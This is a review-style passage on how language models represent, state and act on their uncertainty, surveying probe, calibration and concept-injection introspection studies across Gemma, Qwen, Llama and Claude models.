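Several studies report that a model's errors can still be detected from its activations. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is also active on phrases such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still "under investigation". The test excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so the feature picked up some doubt that had not led to a refusal. But the test did not separate the remaining errors by source, so many of them may have been about unfamiliar names.

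Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that misleading information in a prompt often makes models confidently wrong. A probe that combined activations from selected tokens detected unreliable answers better than the output probabilities did. This is compatible with the results of Cheang and colleagues, because a conflict between the prompt and what a model has learned may leave a trace in the activations, whereas an associated error comes from the learned material itself. Goel and colleagues' probe similarly detected planted arithmetic errors that contradicted numbers in the text.

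*HalluSAE* (2026) makes a more direct claim that errors are readable, linking individual autoencoder features to particular kinds of mistake, such as substituting a wrong number or replacing one entity with another. To count against Cheang and colleagues, these features would have to be active on associated errors and inactive on correct answers about the same well-known subjects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* searched all 32,768 features and found no such general marker. One feature promotes the first word of the model's refusals, but the features most typical of wrong answers concerned topic and phrasing. We would expect this from the circuit in Claude, where a wrong answer can occur simply because nothing triggers a refusal. Still, a search in one small model can't rule out signals that its autoencoder failed to separate.

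A detector may also fail on kinds of questions it was not trained on. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly on 16 datasets covering facts, science, common sense, mathematics and programming. For Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% to 76%, depending on the dataset. The probes' directions in activation space were mostly close to perpendicular, and a probe trained on one dataset was often no better than chance on another. The main exceptions were related datasets, such as three sets of mathematical word problems.

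Cohen and colleagues interpret this as several distinct kinds of uncertainty within one model. The probes could instead have learned which topics or wordings are difficult in each dataset, which would also make them fail on other datasets. Averaged over the 16 datasets, accuracy was only slightly higher for a Llama with 8 billion parameters (69%) than for one with 1 billion (67%). Instruction tuning raised the larger Llama's accuracy to 73% but left Qwen3-14B's at 72%.

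A detector that reads activations should therefore work when the subject is obscure, and have a fair chance of working when the answer conflicts with something in the prompt, provided that its training included similar questions. It will probably miss many false answers caused by a strong association with a familiar subject. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking these answers against an outside source. A system that consults the source only when its detector flags an answer would skip many of the answers that need checking.

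## Stated confidence and the confidence inside the model

Most users and many developers see only a model's replies, because companies often sell access to a model without revealing its activations or token probabilities. They can't use a detector that reads activations, so they depend on stated confidence, which may be a number such as "90%" or a hedge such as "probably". Stated confidence is informative only if the model's internal signs of doubt affect what it writes.

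### A forecaster that overstates its confidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with a probe in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that predicts news events. The company Eternis, where some of the researchers work, made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in forecasting. Each prompt contains a question about a future event and news articles that may be relevant. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

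The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. They tried all 36 layers, several points in the reasoning and three ways of combining activations from many tokens, and chose a probe that reads layer 21 late in the reasoning. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The model's stated probabilities were nearly right below 50% and much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time.

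The equal AUROCs are evidence against the suggestion in the paper's title that the Eternis model has knowledge it doesn't express. The probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. It was better calibrated because it had learned from thousands of labelled forecasts how often such forecasts come true, and nobody had corrected the stated confidence in the same way. Someone with those labels could do so without access to the model's internals, by reading "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%, much as temperature scaling corrects an image classifier's outputs.

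Two general-purpose models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave a different result. Their probes also ranked the answers better.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

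Some of this advantage could have come from the text, because the models sometimes wrote an answer or a probability partway through their reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. When Sarfati and colleagues excluded such cases, the AUROC advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash was 0.055, which could be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air it was 0.110, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.069 to 0.149. GLM-4.5-Air is therefore the study's best example of a model whose activations contain information about its errors that its stated confidence lacks and that rescaling could not add.

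### What the written reasoning adds

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence summarizes the reasoning written before it. They made a larger Eternis model, with 32 billion parameters, answer immediately by inserting an empty block where its reasoning would normally go. Its stated confidence hardly changed (the rank correlation across test questions was 0.90), and its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

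In the smaller model, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. One thing the model could detect that early is whether the articles contain the answer. The model answered 86–94% of questions correctly when they did and roughly 30% when they didn't.

The researchers also removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast with the old one. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases.

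Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. The text comparison measured overlap in words and characters, so it could have missed a short but important change in the argument. The model also usually disclosed its source when the researchers inserted a misleading, made-up article. It adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on 2.5%.

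### How closely the two signals agree

A broader comparison suggests that stated confidence usually follows internal confidence only weakly. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks, including grammar judgment and general-knowledge questions, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave the chosen answer's token.

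Across individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the confidence inside the model averaged 0.135, so one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. A user can therefore learn something from stated confidence about how sure a model tends to be on a kind of task, but very little about how sure it is on a particular question.

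The low correlation doesn't prove that models lack access to their own probabilities. Many of the models gave nearly every answer a high rating, such as 8 or 10, which left little variation to correlate with the token probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities were also often close to 100%. These models had a higher calibration error for stated confidence than the base models (0.287 versus 0.191), although their ratings correlated with their token probabilities at least as well as the base models' ratings did. Cues such as criticism or approval in the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

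Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of what a model could report about its errors, so it helps to compare stated confidence with probes trained on correctness. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) made this comparison for five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, asking each for its confidence before and after it answered. In nearly all settings, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly better after the answer than before it. Even after the answer, the best probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. The probes had learned from labelled questions of the same kinds, an advantage that a user's prompt does not provide.

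Kale then trained a second predictor to estimate the later probe's output from only the activations before the answer. It recovered much of the improvement in calibration. Before generating an answer, a system could use such an estimate to decide whether to search for documents.

Probes are not always better calibrated than stated confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studied models that decide which of two replies is better. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned for judging. On a difficult test set, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.263, compared with 0.135 for a probe. On an easier set, the figures were 0.007 and 0.190. The model was nearly always right on the easier set, so its usual high stated confidence was accurate there, whereas the probe had been trained on harder examples and its estimates were too low. A low calibration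 error on one dataset may therefore show only that a model's usual level of confidence matches its accuracy on that dataset.

### How a model produces the number

When a model is asked how sure it is of an answer, it might evaluate the answer at that moment, or it might have already done so as it finished the answer and retrieve that evaluation when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, tested these two possibilities in the company's model Gemma 3 27B.

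The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, which ends in a colon. This order makes the test possible because at each position the model can attend only to that position and earlier text, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request. If those activations influence the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before the request.

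The model's internal activations influence the confidence it states. Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases, and shifted the activations along it. The shift changed the stated confidence rating most in layers 21 to 25 when applied at the line break, and most in layers 30 to 35 when applied at the final colon. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

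Swapping activations between questions provides even better evidence. The researchers took a question that the model gave a high rating and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question it gave a low rating. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings changed the output much less, so the activations at the line break seem to carry the model's evaluation of the answer and not just the answer's content.

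The researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt. Blocking the final colon from attending to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking it from attending to the question or the answer changed the rating in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. This supports the idea that the model looks up a stored evaluation. Since most ratings stayed the same even when the line break was blocked, the information must also reach the colon by other routes.

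It is less clear what the model stores. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That evaluation was different but not better, since the ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. Some of what the model adds, such as a topic's familiarity, may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

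### Where the excess comes in

If a model evaluates its answer before it states a confidence, something between those two steps could inflate the number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such inflation in two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers with high ratings and replaced them in the prompt with the correct ones. In many cases the rating dropped, so the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

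Zhao and colleagues used these cases to trace which components raise the rating. Most were in the middle and later layers and acted at the last position before the number. In the Qwen model, nearly all of the ten most important components were MLPs in the last third of the network, and eight of the ten recurred on all three sets of questions. When the researchers shifted the activations of the top ten away from overconfidence, Qwen's calibration error on one set fell from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, they replaced the activations of the top ten with a fixed average, and the error fell from 0.570 to 0.018.

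The second result's almost perfect calibration error may not be of much use, because a model that gives every answer the same rating can have a calibration error of 0. If such a model is right 20% of the time and always gives 20%, its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, close to Llama's 0.161 after the intervention. Replacing activations with the same average for every question would tend to make the ratings more alike, so the intervention may have removed the differences in confidence between answers along with the excess confidence. Comparing the AUROC before and after the intervention would show whether it did.

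### From doubt to declining

A model's uncertainty could affect its behavior even if the model states that uncertainty badly. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether one internal signal serves several purposes. The researchers found directions in Llama's residual stream that track the uncertainty in its scores for the options of multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence, and to its choice to answer a question or delegate it.

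Steering the activations along these directions changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects. The signal is therefore enough to influence delegation, but the model doesn't depend on it alone. These results are stronger evidence than a successful probe because they connect one representation to the model's answer, its reporting and its actions.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined the decision to abstain in more detail. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option, which allowed them not to answer. The researchers modelled the choice as follows:

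P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and confidence is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer in the first round. Difficulty is GPT-4o's average accuracy on the question over 20 runs, so a higher value means an easier question. If we ignore difficulty and suppose that β₀ is 4 and β_C is −10, the sum is zero at a confidence of 40%. The model would be equally likely to answer or abstain at that confidence, and more likely to abstain below it.

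Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the alternatives the researchers tested, such as the question's topic and structure. The models' stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The additional information in stated confidence therefore seems to influence what the models do.

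The researchers also steered Gemma's activations, and the model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. The changes were at most 6% of the length of the activation vector, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had added vectors about twice as long as the activations.

However, the way the researchers built the steering direction weakens the conclusion. They contrasted questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. The direction therefore includes a tendency to abstain, so steering along it should be expected to change how often the model abstains. Using a direction from the first round, when the model could not abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

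Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

In an informal experiment on a smaller relative, Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracies on the two groups). But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals didn't indicate which questions had answers. The probe's score is probably inflated, because the two groups in SelfAware are worded differently. The refusal rates also depend on another small language model's judgment of which replies counted as refusals. Even so, the model clearly wasn't using the information the probe found to refuse the right questions.

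### Scoring rules that reward a guess

Models may behave this way partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more points than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such scoring rewards guessing, and discussed a scoring rule that penalises errors.

The rule sets a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns on average:

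*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

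| Chance of being right | Expected points, no penalty | Expected points, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A model can follow this rule well only if its confidence is accurate. The Eternis forecaster would answer whenever its confidence was 93%, but those forecasts come true only 70% of the time, so it would lose an average of 0.2 points on each (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). Training with this penalty would discourage such answers, but it would not reward a model for distinguishing 80% confidence from 99%, because the model would answer in both cases.

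A reward based on a model's stated confidence can train it to state that confidence accurately. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability, to the reward for a right answer. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is best on average when the stated probability is accurate. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected squared error is 0.21 when the model states 70% and about 0.27 when it states 95%.

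Training of this general kind helps, but probes are still useful. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a related method that optimises the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, then tested it on competition mathematics. After a simple recalibration, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than a probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best measure that did not use activations.

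### Training a model to say how sure it is

A model's stated confidence can match the chance that its answer is right, which is ordinary calibration, or it can match the model's internal confidence, which researchers call faithful calibration. If a model always answers "London" to a question whose answer is Paris, a faithful statement would be "I'm certain". A calibrated statement would express doubt, but the model may have no internal sign to base that doubt on.

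Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models for the second target while also rewarding accuracy and ordinary calibration. They estimated internal confidence from how much a model's sampled replies agree, without probes. The model writes several replies to each question, giving a confidence after every sentence, and earns more reward when those confidences match the level of agreement.

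The new element is a second judgement. The model also predicts what share of its own confidence statements are faithful, and the researchers calculate:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a reply is more faithful than the average reply to the same question, the training algorithm multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose a reply's reward for faithfulness is 0.2 above average and half of its confidence statements are faithful. The advantage becomes about 0.37 if the model predicted 90% (Z = 0.84) and 0.40 if it predicted 50% (Z = 1).

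Liu and colleagues used 2,000 factual questions for training and ten datasets, including mathematics and science, for testing. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the second judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. It is less certain that the gains came from having the model predict its own faithfulness. In the example, a very poor prediction and a perfect one lead to similar rewards, and both nearly double the weight on faithfulness compared with ordinary training. Some of the improvement may come from that extra weight.

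Another language model then turned the numbers into hedges that suit the context. People preferred these hedges to those from an earlier training method in at least 95% of cases, finding them more varied, natural, helpful and suitable. They judged the quality of the writing, so this doesn't show that the hedges led them to trust the right answers.

### Frontier models and their users

Larger commercial models have the same problem. On Liu and colleagues' scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, even when prompted to express their uncertainty faithfully. They answered 69–78% of questions correctly, far more than the two small models, so greater accuracy evidently does not make a model's stated confidence faithful. The small models had the advantage of being trained on this measure, but the commercial models' scores still leave plenty of room for improvement.

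Kale's tests of GPT-5.4 (the March 2026 version) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results. The confidence the models stated before answering had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. The first two figures are not far above guessing and about the same as those for the much smaller open models. Confidence stated after answering was a better guide to correctness on mathematics, probably because working through a problem can reveal mistakes. Nobody outside the companies can train a probe on these models' activations to find out how much more information about correctness they contain.

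In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that longer reasoning can improve a model's answers while making the model worse at judging them. They also cite debates between language models in which both sides claimed a high probability of winning, although only one could win.

The survey cites work by Steyvers and others that found users judge a model's accuracy significantly better when it expresses its confidence faithfully. But users who learn that a model's hedges are informative will also have more reason to believe its unhedged claims. If a model is trained to match its stated confidence to its own consistency, those claims would include its consistent errors.

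## Asking models to report a change made to their own activations

A user can ask a language model how it reached an answer as well as how sure it is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did so in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the model's circuit for familiar names. They found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates roughly how large the sum is, and another determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Claude correctly answers 95, but when asked how it got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens.

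Claude explained addition the way people do, and models learn from text that people wrote. Training on this text teaches a model to add correctly and to explain addition well, but it doesn't require the explanation to match the method the model used. Claude might well have given the same explanation whichever method it used, so its explanation is not evidence that it can observe its own computation.

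True self-descriptions can be equally uninformative. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training data contained that fact. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four criteria for counting a model's description of an internal state as introspective:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
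3. Internality: this influence runs inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered that it is in the state, instead of merely turning the state into words.

Claude's account of its addition fails the accuracy criterion, and the model that calls itself a transformer fails the grounding criterion. A model that notices after three sentences that it keeps mentioning the sea fails the internality criterion, because any reader could notice the same thing. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the part of a network that makes the word "love" more likely, then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because that phrase fits the question, and then write "love" only because the stimulation has made it the most probable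 next word.

### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey did this with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at one layer.

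When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1's activations, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything connected with the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, affirmed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. In trials using vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, more often than the older Claude models. In 100 trials without injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything.

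The 20% figure is for the best combination of layer and strength, with the layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while strong ones overwhelmed the model, which in one case reported a speck of dust instead of a thought about dust. In another trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

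Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. Injecting the same vectors did not make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions it normally answers "no". To test whether Claude was claiming to detect a concept just to have an opportunity to talk about it, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply to a sentence, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a different word's vector, or injecting the right one only after the reply, did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to compare a reply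 with what it was preparing to say, which is a plausible everyday use for access to earlier activations. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one where Claude best detected injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

### How a disturbance leads to "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study that Lindsey co-wrote, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They used 500 concepts and measured detection (whether the model reports an injected thought) separately from identification (whether it names the right one). At their main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections and gave no false alarms. To trace the circuit, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP computes. It works roughly as follows:

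1. The injected vector activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after the injection. Each responds more strongly the further the activations move in one particular direction.
2. These suppress "gate" features in later layers, which favour the answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can report an injected thought.

The main gate is most active when nothing has disturbed the activations, and its activity falls whether the experimenters add a concept vector or subtract it. Many evidence carriers with different preferred directions can together produce this pattern, which a single transcoder feature could not compute from the vector because it would respond in only one direction.

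To test the circuit, the researchers reset its most important gates to the values they have without injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into clean ones made the model report an injection in up to 25% of cases. When the researchers reset the evidence carriers instead, the main gate became about twice as active. No small group of carriers was essential, probably because there are hundreds of thousands of them. The circuit resembles Claude's circuit for names, which also defaults to a negative answer that specific evidence can override.

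The version of Gemma without post-training reported detecting a thought in about 40% of injected trials and 42% of clean ones, so it could not tell them apart. OLMo 3.1 32B shows when this ability appears, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. Training the model to imitate example answers did not help. Direct preference optimisation was the first stage after which it detected some injections with almost no false alarms.

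Macar and colleagues then retrained the imitation-stage OLMo model in several ways. The table gives the share of injected trials in which the model claimed a detection minus the share of clean trials in which it did.

| Training | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation, with pairs of preferred and rejected replies | +14.4 |
| The same pairs with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
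| The same pairs with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse replies therefore seems to matter far more than their topic. Macar and colleagues don't know why this contrast leads to a circuit that detects injections, which models don't encounter in ordinary training. Several studies also found that changing the prompt or the model can raise detection rates considerably, so rates under ordinary conditions probably understate models' ability to detect injections.

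### Saying where the change is

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice among eleven answers. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters inject a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The prompt text is the same in every case. Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't use its own reply as evidence.

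A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers tried digits, letters and number words as labels, both in their usual order and shuffled.

| Model | Right position, average | Range across label types | Right "none" on clean trials, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 44–65% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 27–72% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 39–84% | 88% |

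These averages overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test. They did, however, measure the final accuracy on new tokens and on concepts they had not used to search for the circuit. Llama also gave many false alarms with some labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" on only 13% of clean trials.

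The researchers found that different attention heads influence whether the model reports a change and which position it names. For the first role, they chose 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model, about 3–4% of its heads. When they reset these heads' outputs to their values from a run without the change, the model answered "none" much more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. These heads attend to the token just after the altered one. Redirecting their attention to another position often changed the answer to that position.

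In the most informative test, Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3–5%. But when the gate heads had their clean values, giving the router heads information about a position did not fully restore the reports. The two groups' roles are not completely separate, since both can affect how often the model reports a change.

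Macar and colleagues had found that no individual attention head mattered much for detection in Gemma 3 27B, and they attributed detection mainly to MLPs. Both results may be right, because a model has to carry information from one token to another to name a position. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs.

### A general shift towards "yes"

Injection might simply make a model more inclined to answer "yes". Lindsey's control questions seem to rule this out, but he counted answers, and counting can miss a general shift toward "yes". A model's preference depends on its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" before the softmax. Suppose this difference is −2 for the question about injected thoughts and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and injection adds 4 to both. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 88% for the first question, but only from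 0.005% to 0.25% for the second. The model would then usually report an injected thought and still deny that the Earth is flat, even though injection shifted both differences equally.

There is evidence of such shifts in open models. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor Godet on a Mistral model, where injection moved the scores about as much for "Do you believe that 1 + 1 = 3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. An informal comparison of 14 open models found that, on average, injection did not move the scores more for the question about injected thoughts than for other questions, although some models showed large effects in one direction or the other.

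Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added more demanding controls. When they asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injected thought, at many layers it said "yes" as often as when they asked about itself. At one setting, it reported that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At a few layers, however, the model claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it said "yes" to any of the control questions. A tendency to say "yes" therefore accounts for only some of the detections.

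Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends only on how far a vector pushes the model towards "yes". If it did, a vector and its opposite could not both cause detection. They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected both the result and its opposite. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both injections led to a detection in 23% of cases.

The ten-position task best addresses this objection, because a shift towards "yes" could lead a model to report some position but would not help it pick the right one. Earlier results that rely on detection rates from a yes-or-no question are still hard to interpret unless the researchers also compared the underlying scores.

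### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald also argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected the injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, but Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% and Llama in at most 13%. The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept, whereas a model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as "ocean" for "river".

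Three further experiments separated detection from identification. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand improved identification more than detection. Stopping the injection before the reply left detection almost unchanged, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. A model therefore seems to often detect the injection first and name the concept only if the continuing injection has made that word probable enough.

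Lederman and Mahowald compare this to psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic account of human introspection, in which people often make up explanations for their behaviour. On this view, the success rate in Lindsey's experiment combines a genuine detection with a concept name that the injection supplies. Lindsey partly agrees. He is not surprised that a model influenced by a concept vector names the concept, and he finds the detection more interesting.

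In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present evidence that some information about the concept does survive. They injected a vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a scripted conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could rely only on activations stored from that turn. By default, the model almost always denied an injection. But when they converted the activations in late layers directly into word probabilities, "yes" was much more probable after an injection. This difference mostly disappeared in the last two or three layers.

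They also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine, again reading its choice from a late layer. With the most favourable prompt, this choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for nine equally likely concepts. The model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

A general shift towards "yes" could not produce this result, but Lederman and Mahowald object that the stored activations may make a concept's name more probable without the model recognising anything about its own state. The experiment can't distinguish this from introspection, so it is better evidence that the information persists than that the model has introspective access to it.

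### A failed replication

An informal replication with Llama 3.1 405B failed. A researcher injected two concepts across 400 trials and found no successes by Lindsey's standard, and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low strengths the concept had no visible effect, and at high strengths the replies became nonsense. The researcher suggested that the ability might be specific to Anthropic's post-training.

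Lederman and Mahowald's results make that conclusion doubtful. The failed attempt injected concepts at layers 70 to 100 of 126. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Llama did best at layer 30, and at layer 80 it named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would yield at most three successes. The model in the failed attempt also ran at reduced numerical precision. However, Lederman and Mahowald's rates for Llama, even at the best layer, leave out incoherent replies, which Lindsey counts as failures. So although Llama detects some injections, these results don't show that it matches Claude Opus 4.1.

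### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Even a model that reliably reports injections might be responding to something simpler than a change in its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They separated the two claims by adding trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model did about equally well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights, so it apparently could not distinguish the two kinds of change.

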